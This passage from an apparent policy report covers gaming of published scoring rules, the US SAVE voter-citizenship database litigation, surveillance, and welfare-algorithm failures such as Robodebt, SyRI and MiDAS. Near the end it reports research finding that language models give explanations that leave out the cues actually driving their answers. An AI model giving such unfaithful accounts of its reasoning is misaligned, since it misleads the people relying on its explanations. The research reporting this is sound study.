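People can also change the behavior that a system measures. Computer scientists call the study of this problem strategic classification. Suppose an agency gives a benefit worth 10 to every applicant who scores at least 50. Applicants know the threshold and can fake extra points at a cost of 0.5 each. An applicant who scores 40 spends 5 to reach the threshold and gains 5 overall. Faking 20 points would cost the full 10, so faking benefits anyone whose true score is above 30 but below 50.

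If the agency expects this, it can raise the threshold to 70. Only people above 50 will then find it worthwhile to reach the threshold, so the agency pays the people it meant to pay. But an honest applicant who scores 55 has to fake 15 points, which takes effort worth 7.5 of the 10 she was entitled to. If 100 applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 100, about 20 of them fake under either threshold, and their effort is worth 5 on average. The higher threshold wastes as much effort as the lower one, but all of it now comes from people who deserved the benefit.

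The higher threshold works even less well when some people are better at faking. If each faked point takes the honest applicant 1 unit of effort, she would need 15 units to get a benefit worth 10, so she gives up. Someone who scores 35 but needs only 0.25 units per point can pass with 8.75. The agency is then partly selecting for skill at faking, which would help it only if the people it wants to reach were also the better fakers.

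Plenty of evidence shows that people respond this way. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study in Indonesia where adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport ownership by 16 percent in a later survey. After local officials in Colombia learned the formula that decided who qualified for social programs, manipulation amounted to 7 percent of the national health and social security budget.

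Agencies and companies usually respond by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model when its predictions go wrong. Secrecy prevents Ana from finding out what the agency got wrong, and people may work out the rule anyway. Retraining can also be slow. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues designed to show how standard methods can fail, a rule with an average squared error of 0.27 had an error of almost 4,000 once people began to game it. The first retraining cut the error to 626, but it took about a thousand rounds to get near 2. A rule that allowed for gaming from the start had an error of 1.9 immediately. If nobody had gamed it, though, its error would have been about 9, compared with 0.27 for the standard rule.

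In 2016 Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved that no known method can, in general, quickly find a nearly optimal rule of this kind, though they found an efficient method that works when the money or effort needed for faking follows certain patterns. To find such a rule, a designer has to know how much money or effort people need to fake each thing the rule measures.

### A rule that people could read

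*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) measured those costs in Kenya and then tested a rule that accounted for them. Its experiment imitated apps that decide whether to lend to someone based on how she uses her phone. More than 1,500 people in Nairobi agreed to install an app that recorded data such as how many calls they made and texts they sent, but not the content.

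In some weeks participants got no reward for changing their behavior, so the researchers could see how they normally used their phones. In other weeks the app paid them for one type of action, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. The model assumes that each extra action is more trouble than the last, so people stop when the next one is more trouble than the reward is worth. Each behavior has a cost figure *c*, and someone who earns a reward *r* per action adds *r*/*c* actions a week. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) puts *c* at 0.035 for sending a text, 0.48 for making a call and 1.11 for receiving one, with rewards measured in US cents. A reward of one cent per action would therefore bring about 29 extra texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and about one extra incoming call, which depends on someone else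 deciding to call.

The researchers then calculated rules that should still predict well after people had responded to them. A standard rule for guessing income subtracted about half a shilling for every text a person sent and added about two-thirds of a shilling for every call. The adjusted rule cut the weight on texts by four-fifths and on calls by a fifth. It also counted evening texts.

In the final weeks, participants got messages offering up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Participants were assigned at random to be paid under a standard or an adjusted rule, and to see the rule or not. Those who saw it got the formula in plain words and a screen with sliders for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

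Publishing the standard rules made them perform 23 percent worse. Publishing the adjusted rules made them only 9.3 percent worse, though the margin of error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 percent. For income, the researchers' model forecast how large the typical error would be in each case, in dollars:

| Rule for guessing income | Secret | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
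| Adjusted | 3.58 | 3.59 |

In these forecasts, the adjusted rule does very slightly worse if it stays secret and clearly better if people can see it. People in the experiment did game the adjusted rules, so openness led to a larger loss in practice than this forecast for income might suggest.

The experiment is much better evidence about how people game a rule than about how well phones reveal income. In the 2020 version of the study, twelve kinds of phone use together explained only about 2 percent of the variation in income among participants, and about the same for intelligence. An agency with a more accurate rule would have more to lose by publishing it. The stakes were also small, and each reward lasted a week. Someone who could gain a year's rent would probably try harder, although the researchers did hold sessions where participants discussed how to change their phone use.

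The published rules were unusually easy to read. Each rewarded only a few behaviors, and the researchers rounded the numbers because people in focus groups had trouble with decimals. A neural network with billions of weights could not be described in a text message, so the 9.3 percent is the loss from publishing a simple rule. An agency that now uses a more complex model would also lose any accuracy it gave up by simplifying.

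However, the experiment could not measure one of the main benefits of openness, letting people like Ana correct mistakes. The app counted calls and texts automatically, so participants who saw the rule had a reason to change their behavior but no errors in their records to correct.

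## Government AI systems observed at work on population data

Government agencies seldom let outsiders watch their systems work. Much of what the public knows about American systems comes from lawsuits, because agencies have to show judges their internal papers. The best-documented case is a database that the US government rebuilt in 2025 to check whether registered voters are citizens. According to the court papers, it compares records and returns one of a fixed list of answers, and does not use a model that has learned from past cases. But AI tools also depend on this matching, because a model can combine records only after someone has connected them.

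### The Privacy Act and the new database

In the 1960s, officials proposed a federal data center that would combine what different agencies held on each person, probably filed by Social Security number. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026), recounts how a public outcry ended the plan and led to the Privacy Act of 1974. Under the act, an agency may not give a person's record to another agency without the person's consent, unless an exception applies. The most important exception is for a "routine use" compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. In 1988 Congress also required agencies to have a written agreement before they match records by computer.

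The act also makes agencies easier for the public to read. An agency that changes a system of records must first publish a notice and give people 30 days to comment on any new use. The notice has to list the uses, name the responsible official and explain how people can see and contest their own records.

For about 40 years, agencies used the SAVE database (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) mainly to check the immigration status of noncitizens who applied for benefits. They looked up one person at a time and needed a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) identification number, which most people born in the United States do not have. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to help states check their voters' citizenship. Two months later DHS connected SAVE to Social Security's master file, which covers most Americans, and let states upload their whole voter lists.

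DHS did not publish a notice until October 31, five months after the launch. By then, the League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center had sued. Internal DHS papers from that July and September described the new system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act and warned that gaps in Social Security's citizenship data could produce false results.

### One voter's record

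Rosa is an invented voter whose case follows the steps in the court's account. She got her Social Security number in 2009 as a legal immigrant with permission to work, and became a citizen in 2018. People don't have to tell Social Security about a change of citizenship until they need a new card or claim a benefit, so her file still lists her as a noncitizen.

An election official uploads a spreadsheet listing Rosa and thousands of other people. Her entry includes her name, date of birth, the last four digits of her Social Security number and the reason for the check. SAVE sends the details to Social Security, which returns her full nine-digit number, the outdated citizenship code, her place of birth and whether she has died. If the file also includes her immigration number, SAVE searches other federal databases. DHS staff review the result and may find that she is a citizen.

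If there is no immigration number, the automatic search ends and SAVE prompts the state for one. The state probably doesn't have one, so it must write to Rosa for proof of citizenship. Some states give voters only a month to reply, and others suspend the registration immediately, according to AP's *Critics fear a midterm purge* (2026). If Rosa has moved and the letter goes to her old flat, she may learn about the problem only when she tries to vote.

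### How many flags are wrong

In May 2026 the agency that runs SAVE said that 60 million checks had identified about 24,000 potential noncitizens (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). *Preventing Alien Voting* (2026), a two-page DHS summary, reports that 25 states had checked more than 68 million records by June 22, and gives totals of over 28,000 noncitizens and over 400,000 dead people. DHS had also referred more than 20,000 names to its investigators, according to The Washington Times (2026).

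A flag does not prove that someone is a noncitizen. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters whom SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship. If that were true nationally, about 7,000 of the 28,000 would be citizens, or one in every 10,000 people checked. SAVE would then be right about 99.99 percent of citizens, but one in four of the people it flagged would be a citizen. One county may not be typical, however, and the others flagged there may have included citizens who had not yet shown proof.

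States that looked closely found few noncitizens on their voter rolls. Utah officials spent months examining 2 million registered voters and confirmed one noncitizen, who had never voted, according to PolitiFact. Louisiana ran nearly all of its 2.9 million voters through SAVE and identified 79 "likely noncitizens" who had voted at least once since the 1980s.

DHS was less careful with states that did not use SAVE. It claimed to have found more than 250,000 noncitizens on the rolls of California, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Nevada by using public voter files. *DHS acknowledges the noncitizen numbers it touted on voter rolls were inflated* (Joffe-Block and Parks, 2026) reports that DHS later told states the data were preliminary. *DHS noncitizen voter claims unravel in Nevada* (Rivas, 2026) reports that Nevada then checked 185 people DHS had identified as noncitizens and said all of them were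 citizens.

State officials have had as much trouble reading the federal government as Ana had reading her benefits agency. Rivas (2026) reports in *Washington state finds U.S. citizens on DOJ's noncitizen voter list* that Washington received a federal list of more than 400 alleged noncitizens without an explanation of how it was compiled. State officials could check the names and found that some belonged to citizens, but they could not check the method used to compile the list.

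### The rulings

On June 22, 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan set aside the new version of SAVE. She found that it broke the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act's ban on disclosing Social Security numbers, and the Administrative Procedure Act. On September 25 the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government use it again while the case continues. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters in the 90 days before a federal election, but the majority wrote that states may still look into individuals and that the judge's order prevented SAVE from helping them. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalized citizens, as Texas Public Radio reports in *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

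The Justice Department asked the states for their complete voter files. Eighteen cooperated fully, according to CBS News' *Judge strikes down DOJ's policy of reviewing state voter rolls*. The department sued most of the others and lost at least 23 times in district courts. It passed the files it received to Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026).

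On October 9 Sooknanan struck down this project too, and the Justice Department has appealed. On November 2, the day before the midterm elections, another judge found that neither the Justice Department nor DHS has legal authority to distribute lists of supposed noncitizens to election officials, according to *The Trump administration's voter roll crusade could continue* (Joffe-Block, 2026).

The Justice Department also sued to make California set aside the ballots of about 20,000 people on such a list. Judge David Carter refused, and called the process behind the list "rife with uncertainty and errors." After the Supreme Court declined to step in, the department dropped the suit a week before a hearing that might have revealed how DHS compiled the list. It said that by the hearing, election workers would have mixed the disputed ballots with the rest.

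### Bought data and deportation

The Privacy Act gives people little protection when an agency buys data that a company has collected. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches, generally does not protect information people give to a business such as a bank or telephone company. In 2018 the Court made an exception for long-term records of a phone's location, but the general rule still stands.

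*Opacity as Constitutional Capacity* (Alston and Carugati) cites a 2022 study by Nina Wang and colleagues of the data ICE could look up, much of it through commercial brokers. ICE had data on drivers' movements in cities where about 75 percent of Americans live, and could find three in four adults through their utility records. Flock Safety, founded in 2017, runs about 90,000 cameras that read license plates. They make around 20 billion readings a month, or roughly 70 for every vehicle in the country, and police can search these readings nationwide.

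ICE also gets data from other agencies. In 2025 it asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 before a judge halted the exchange in November. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns because they believed the tax agency would keep the returns confidential.

In January 2026, the news site 404 Media reported on a user guide it had obtained for ELITE, a Palantir tool that ICE uses. ELITE shows possible deportation targets on a map, provides a file on each person and scores how likely the address is to be current. Some of the addresses come from the federal health department, which oversees Medicaid, the insurance program for people with low incomes. A patient who gives her clinic a new address could therefore be helping agents find her. To learn how often the scores are wrong, ICE would have to compare them with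 what agents found at each address.

### China

China's government uses similar tools to prevent protest. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) doubt that these tools can predict who will cause trouble, because people who fear the state hide what they think. They use coded language, leave their phones at home and express loyalty they do not feel, so a model trained on their data learns how people behave when they think they are being watched. Local officials distort the data further by suppressing reports when Beijing wants calm and inflating them when it wants vigilance.

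Anastasopoulos and Lian add that active opponents are rare, so false alarms outnumber correct ones. The same can happen when police search for the owners of pseudonymous accounts. A system that is right 99 percent of the time would wrongly flag about 10,000 people in every million. The police can follow up these false leads and anger the public, or raise the threshold for flagging someone and miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that China alternates between these two approaches.

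Their main example is the health code, an app that marked each person green, yellow or red during the pandemic. A red code could keep someone at home, often without explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022 officials in Henan province deliberately gave false red codes to 1,317 people who had money in failing local banks, apparently to stop them from traveling to protest. Protests against pandemic controls spread across China that November, and the government dropped most of the controls in December.

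These episodes show that surveillance did not prevent protest, but they do not show how much protest there would have been without it. Martin Beraja and colleagues tried to estimate this in *AI-tocracy* (2023) by combining Chinese police contracts for facial recognition with news-based records of local unrest. They found that local governments bought more of the technology after unrest. Protests are more common in certain weather, and that weather led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. Reporters may have found it harder to cover protests in those places, which would make the technology look more effective than it was.

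In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they received a digital surveillance system. Local governments then spent more on security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public goods. This fits the fiscal contract argument, since a government that can identify its opponents has less need to keep everyone else content.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that facial recognition works well for finding a person police already have a picture of. They doubt that AI can find future opponents among people with no record, and neither study tested this. But they go too far in claiming that better technology cannot solve the problem of false leads. A system that wrongly flagged one person in 100,000 would produce only ten false leads per million people. Some governments may also be willing to question thousands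 of innocent people.

### How people behave when they think they are being read

People in democracies also seem to become more cautious about what they look up online. In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone and internet data on a huge scale. Jonathon Penney (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism then fell by almost 30 percent. The Boston Marathon bombing two months earlier had probably raised interest in such articles, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker (2017) found a similar drop in Google searches for terms that people thought could get them into trouble with the US government. Neither study could follow individuals, so some people may have looked for the same information elsewhere.

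When Penney later surveyed about 1,200 American internet users, 62 percent said they would be less likely to write or speak about certain subjects online if they knew the government was monitoring them. People are not very good at predicting their own behavior, though, and the question may suggest there is something to fear.

In *Fear and the Safety Net*, Marcella Alsan and Crystal Yang studied a program that began in 2008 and checked the fingerprints of everyone local police arrested against immigration databases. Counties joined at different times, so Alsan and Yang could compare those that had joined with those that had not. After a county joined, fewer Hispanic citizens signed up for food assistance and subsidized health insurance, especially in households that included noncitizens. The citizens could not be deported, but they may have worried that applying would lead officials to a relative.

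### What joined records are good for

Joined records can also benefit people. American schools receive lists of children whose families get food assistance and give those children free meals without making their parents fill in another form. In a five-month trial, the US Treasury stopped or recovered $31 million in payments to dead people after Congress gave it temporary access to Social Security's full list of deaths. The Government Accountability Office estimates that fraud costs the federal government between $233 billion and $521 billion a year, though nobody knows how much of this better record matching would prevent.

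The new version of SAVE also has a reasonable purpose. It identified far more dead voters than potential noncitizens, and a state with an accurate list can stop mailing ballots to people who have died. When SAVE confirms that a voter is a citizen, she doesn't have to do anything. Many voting officials thought this could be useful, according to NPR's *33 million voters have been run through a Trump administration citizenship check*. Requiring everyone to show a passport or birth certificate would inconvenience far more people.

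The government can get these benefits and still give the notice that the Privacy Act requires. If DHS had asked for comments first, someone would probably have pointed out that Social Security's records on naturalized citizens were out of date. DHS could then have searched its own naturalization records before returning an answer, or told states never to suspend anyone because of a flag alone.

### Whether mistakes toward visibility last longer

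Alston and Carugati offer a theory of why government surveillance tends to grow. They use "opacity" to mean how much of people's lives the state cannot in practice see. When new surveillance tools appear, courts and legislatures sometimes restrict them too little and sometimes too much. An agency that is restricted too much can start collecting data again once the rule changes, but one that is restricted too little keeps what it has collected, and the people it has already acted against are seldom compensated.

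Suppose five decisions limit what the state can see too strictly and five too loosely. If later governments reverse all the strict ones but only one of the lax ones, the state ends up seeing more than anyone intended, even though the original mistakes were balanced. Alston and Carugati think technology is also speeding up this drift, because each new tool arrives before institutions have dealt with the last.

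They identify three weaknesses in the corrections, and SAVE provides examples of them. Corrections come late. Judge Sooknanan refused to block the new system in November 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown that it would do irreparable harm, and by the time she ruled in their favor, states had canceled some citizens' registrations. Corrections also tend to cover only future collection, though her October ruling applied to voter files the Justice Department already had. Finally, data spreads beyond the office that collected it, and Homeland Security Investigations had received the files by the time of the October ruling. Her June ruling was in force for about three months before the Supreme Court suspended it.

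The courts, however, responded much faster than they had to earlier programs. Sooknanan ruled 13 months after the new SAVE began. The National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk by 2006, and Congress did not end this until 2015. Alston and Carugati emphasize that the replacement program still gathered more than 434 million records in 2018 under just one of its provisions. The end of that program fits their theory less well. Also in 2018, the agency announced that it was deleting the records collected under the program since 2015 because it had received some of them without proper authority. It stopped using the program in 2019, and the law behind it expired in March 2020 when Congress failed to renew it.

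The expiry date mattered because supporters of the program had to win a vote to keep it, whereas most surveillance powers continue unless opponents win a vote to end them. Other systems have ended without an expiry date, including Britain's wartime identity cards and China's health codes, but in both cases the emergency that justified them had passed or was fading.

Mistakes in favor of privacy can also last a long time. The Treasury did not get the full list of deaths until 2023, although Social Security had kept the records for decades. If the delay was a mistake, it protected hardly anyone and lasted longer than the bulk collection of phone records. Alston and Carugati's examples come mostly from policing and intelligence, where agencies push hard to regain lost powers. Officials who want to stop payments to the dead may have less influence.

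Alston and Carugati do not measure opacity in any year, so they cannot show that it is falling faster. A researcher could list every measure since 1974 that expanded or restricted the government's use of personal data, and count how many of each kind were still in force ten years later. The count would leave out secret programs until someone revealed them, which took at least seven years for the phone records.

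## Case reports of people judged by systems they could not read

Voters whom SAVE wrongly flagged could at least learn that their citizenship was in doubt, because election officials wrote to ask for proof of it. People whom a welfare agency wrongly accuses may get only a bill. Courts, journalists and parliaments have examined several such systems closely enough to compare what each agency knew about a person with what that person could learn about its decision. Their findings also show who worked out how each system operated, how long that took and how many people the system affected.

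### An average that nobody earned

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The Department of Human Services relied on recipients to declare their earnings and also received the yearly totals that employers reported to the tax office. Staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, asking the employer for details.

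Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, removed most of this work. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, later investigated it. According to the Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department told recipients to explain the mismatch online. If someone did not reply, or confirmed the total, the computer spread the total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year.

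Suppose a woman earns $2,600 a fortnight for 10 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing in the other 16. Her employer reports $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight over the year. To keep the numbers simple, suppose the full benefit is $600 and the department deducts 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200.

| | Each of 10 fortnights in work | Each of 16 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
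| What she earned | $2,600 | $0 |
| What averaging assigns to her | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on her real earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on the average | $200 | $200 |

She received exactly what she was entitled to. Based on the average, however, she appears to have been overpaid $400 in each of the 16 fortnights when she was unemployed, a debt of $6,400, or $7,040 with a 10 percent penalty. The same average implies that the department owed her $200 for each fortnight she worked, but the scheme checked only for overpayments.

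Averaging gives the right answer if someone earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness at the inquiry, wrote on Austaxpolicy that only about 3 to 10 percent of recipients had stable incomes. He had warned about the error in 2017, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

The department could have avoided the mistake without more data. Victoria Legal Aid pointed out in its test-case submissions that the department already held the woman's fortnightly declarations and could have asked her employer to confirm them. Instead, it used a yearly total that was less detailed but easier to process.

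Recipients had much less information. The department deliberately left its compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online. It asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had advised people to keep payslips for six months. It did not warn people who confirmed their yearly total that the computer would average it. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averages, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

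### Three years after the error was public

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way the government assessed income would not change.

From September 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had once reviewed in a year. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with false debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organizations, had explained to the minister why averaging income produced them. Although the method was now public, the department kept using it for almost three more years.

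Several bodies could have intervened. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, but officials gave him a new legal opinion in favor of averaging. When he pressed them, they also gave him the 2014 advice, with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. He reported that the system raised accurate debts, and ministers quoted him to their critics. An appeals tribunal set aside some debts because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected those people's cases but otherwise ignored the decisions. In August 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the practice was unlawful, and nobody asked the firm to finish the advice.

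Two recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the proceedings. Deanna Amato, who had worked full-time for half the year and studied for the other half, brought the second case. In November 2019 the government settled and accepted a declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

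The Royal Commission then gained access to records that claimants and journalists could not see. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and questioned 115 witnesses, and the consulting firm Deloitte mapped for it how data became debts, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Publications*. Its findings led to more compensation for victims. Recipients had settled a class action in 2020 for $112 million in compensation, but the new evidence persuaded some of them that this was unfair, according to Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025). In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the number of people affected at about 450,000. Lawyers expect to start paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028, nearly twelve years after the mass mailings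 began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The inquiry also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, as TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* reports.

Finding the officials responsible took even longer. The Commission put its recommendations about individuals in a sealed chapter, which the public could not read for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* reports that two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission did not refer either official to prosecutors, because criminal courts could not use key statements from its investigation.

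### Two Dutch systems

The Dutch childcare benefits affair lasted longer. The government paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance, and parents paid the rest. For years the tax office reclaimed a whole year's benefit from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share. In an invented example, a mother who received €10,000 and could document only €1,400 of her €1,500 share would have to repay the entire €10,000. Officials also labeled many parents fraudsters and denied them affordable repayment plans.

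From 2013 a self-learning model helped the Dutch tax office choose which childcare benefit applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) found that a foreign nationality raised an applicant's risk score. Employees who reviewed the highest-scoring files saw the score but not the reasons for it, so they could not have explained it to a parent who asked. The model made some parents more likely to be checked, but the ruinous debts came from the all-or-nothing rule, under which a small gap in a parent's paperwork could mean repaying the whole benefit.

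A lawyer, Eva González Pérez, noticed a pattern among parents who used the same childminding agency. The national ombudsman criticized the tax office in 2017, and reporters and two members of parliament kept asking questions. When some parents finally received their files in 2019, officials had blacked out many pages. One of the tax office's lawyers had advised it in 2017 to compensate parents, but parliament did not see her memo until 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry condemned the tax office, the government and the courts, and the cabinet resigned the next month. The government has since recognized about 40,000 parents as victims.

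SyRI, the other Dutch system, linked records from local councils, the tax office, benefits agencies and other bodies to find people who might be committing fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the records could cover work, fines, taxes, property and housing. Officials had experimented with such links since the 2000s. A project that began in 2005 compared the water use of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their declared living arrangements. DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020) reports that four local authorities used SyRI. Most SyRI projects targeted particular neighborhoods.

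People whom SyRI flagged went into a register for up to two years, and officials told them only if they asked, which they had little reason to do. Civil liberties groups, a trade union and two writers brought the case, so it did not depend on finding a plaintiff who knew they had been flagged. The government refused to disclose the risk model even to the judges, arguing that people would change their behavior if they knew what it looked for. In February 2020 the court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the system was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable."

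### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that compared what claimants had reported with their employers' quarterly wage reports. According to a federal appeals court, MiDAS could spread a worker's wages evenly over a quarter, so that someone who earned nothing in some weeks appeared to have hidden income. Australia later made the same averaging error on a larger scale.

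When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the claimant an online questionnaire, often to an account she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. If she did not answer in time, the system recorded a finding of fraud. The agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, so someone accused of taking $1,000 might owe $5,000. It also seized wages and tax refunds.

Unemployed workers and their lawyers sued in 2015, and the state stopped making fraud findings by computer alone later that year. The agency then reviewed its old decisions. About 85 percent of some 40,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 in which employees had taken some part. The reviews do not show whether the second rate was lower because employees corrected the computer's errors or because they handled easier cases. In 2022 the state agreed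 to pay $20 million to people whose money it had seized.

### A model that its owners abandoned

Amsterdam is an unusual case because the city found the faults itself. In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* described Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to avoid another childcare affair. The model used 15 characteristics, excluding nationality, and staff could see how much each one added to an applicant's score. The city consulted a council of welfare recipients, who opposed the project, and listed its algorithms in a public register.

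The first version of Smart Check still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. The developers adjusted the training data and tried the model on real applications for three months in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The model's calculations were easy to follow, but the new bias appeared only in the live trial. The city dropped the model and gave the journalists the data.

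Sweden's social insurance agency used machine learning to select parents for fraud checks when they claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child, and it refused to tell reporters how the system worked. In November 2024 Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published an analysis of data they had obtained from a supervisory body, which found that the system had disproportionately selected women, people with foreign backgrounds and people on low incomes. An official inspectorate had raised concerns about equal treatment in 2018, but the agency had kept the system.

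### The cases side by side

| System | What the agency knew | What the person could learn | Who read the system | How long it ran | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yearly earnings and her fortnightly declarations | The sum she supposedly owed | Welfare groups, journalists, courts, a Royal Commission | 2015 to 2019 | About 450,000 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Income, nationality, childcare payments | A demand for repayment, and later a blacked-out file | A lawyer, the ombudsman, journalists, parliament | Mid-2000s to 2019 | About 40,000 recognized parents |
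| SyRI | Linked government records | Whether officials had flagged her, if she asked | A court, only in part | 2014 to 2020 | Unknown |
| MiDAS | Quarterly wages and her own reports | An accusation, often in an unused account | Lawyers, journalists, the agency's own review | 2013 to 2015, in its automatic form | More than 40,000 |
| Smart Check | 15 characteristics | The general design of the model | City staff, then journalists | Three months in 2023 | Some wrong flags in the trial |

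The numbers of people are not directly comparable. Australia's figure includes everyone the scheme affected, while the Dutch government counts only parents whose claims it has accepted. How long a system ran is also a poor measure of how hard it was to read, since outsiders understood Robodebt's error after a few months of mass mailings but needed years to stop it.

### Secrecy, complexity and nobody responsible

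Robodebt and MiDAS used rules simple enough to check with a calculator. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that Robodebt "was not technically an AI system." The Dutch childcare model did learn from data, but it did less harm than a recovery rule that anyone could have understood. Complexity therefore explains only part of why people could not read these systems.

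SyRI's main problem was secrecy, because the government would not release the risk model. The phone experiment in Kenya suggests that a designer can limit gaming without hiding the rule. Secrecy also protected Robodebt, even after its method had become public. Outsiders could see that averaging was unfair, but they could not tell that government lawyers had doubted its legality. Only the tribunal, the recipient and the department knew about each tribunal decision against it.

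Making a rule public does not help if nobody takes responsibility for it. Australian ministers relied on the Ombudsman, and he relied on officials who misled him. In the Netherlands, the tax office pointed to the law, and the highest administrative court accepted its strict interpretation until October 2019. All of them could treat the harshness as someone else's decision. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* quotes the head of the Australian Council of Social Service as saying that those who designed and authorized Robodebt had still not been held accountable.

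The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies automating decisions open their rules and algorithms to independent experts, explain the process in plain language and give people a clear way to seek review. It also recommended that the tribunal publish important decisions and that departments have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation of automated decisions in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

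### What AI would change

AI could have prevented Robodebt's particular mistake. A language model can read payslips and written explanations, so a department could compare each fortnight's records without returning to 20,000 manual reviews a year. But the department would have to want an accurate answer, and Robodebt's designers chose not to use better evidence they already had.

A more accurate system could also be harder to challenge. Averaging treated everyone the same way, so one court case could show that a whole class of debts had no legal basis. Suppose averaging wrongly charges 400,000 people, while a learned model wrongly charges 100,000, each because of a different combination of details. One ruling against averaging would clear all 400,000 debts. If the people wrongly charged by the model must appeal one by one and 5 percent of them win, 95,000 would still be charged for debts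 they do not owe. A court could avoid this by ordering the agency to recheck every case, but it would first need evidence that the errors were common.

Outsiders can still test such a model if they obtain it, but a claimant who has only a letter cannot. Rotterdam scored welfare recipients with machine learning until 2021. Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* later got the model and ran invented recipients through it to see which details raised their scores.

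Ana might instead receive an explanation written by a language model. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues added irrelevant cues to prompts, such as example questions whose correct answer was always "A". The cues changed the models' answers, but their explanations hardly ever mentioned them. A fluent letter with the wrong reasons could be worse for Ana than one with only the phrase "following a review," because she would spend her appeal answering a point that had not decided her case.

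### Cases that never became cases

All of these systems came to light in rich democracies with active courts and newspapers, so these cases cannot show how often failures stay hidden. The comparison of digital government across countries has the same limitation.

Counting only exposed cases also makes discovery look faster than it is. Suppose ten faulty systems start in the same year and outsiders expose one every two years. A researcher who collects cases after six years will find three, with an average delay of four years. The average for all ten is eleven years.

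As the table shows, the number of SyRI's victims is unknown, even though the case is famous. SyRI's opponents did not have to find any, because Dutch law let organizations challenge the system on behalf of the public. Where a court will hear only people who can prove that a system harmed them, the systems that people are told least about are the least likely to be challenged.

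## Audits of the rules that make governments disclose their AI systems

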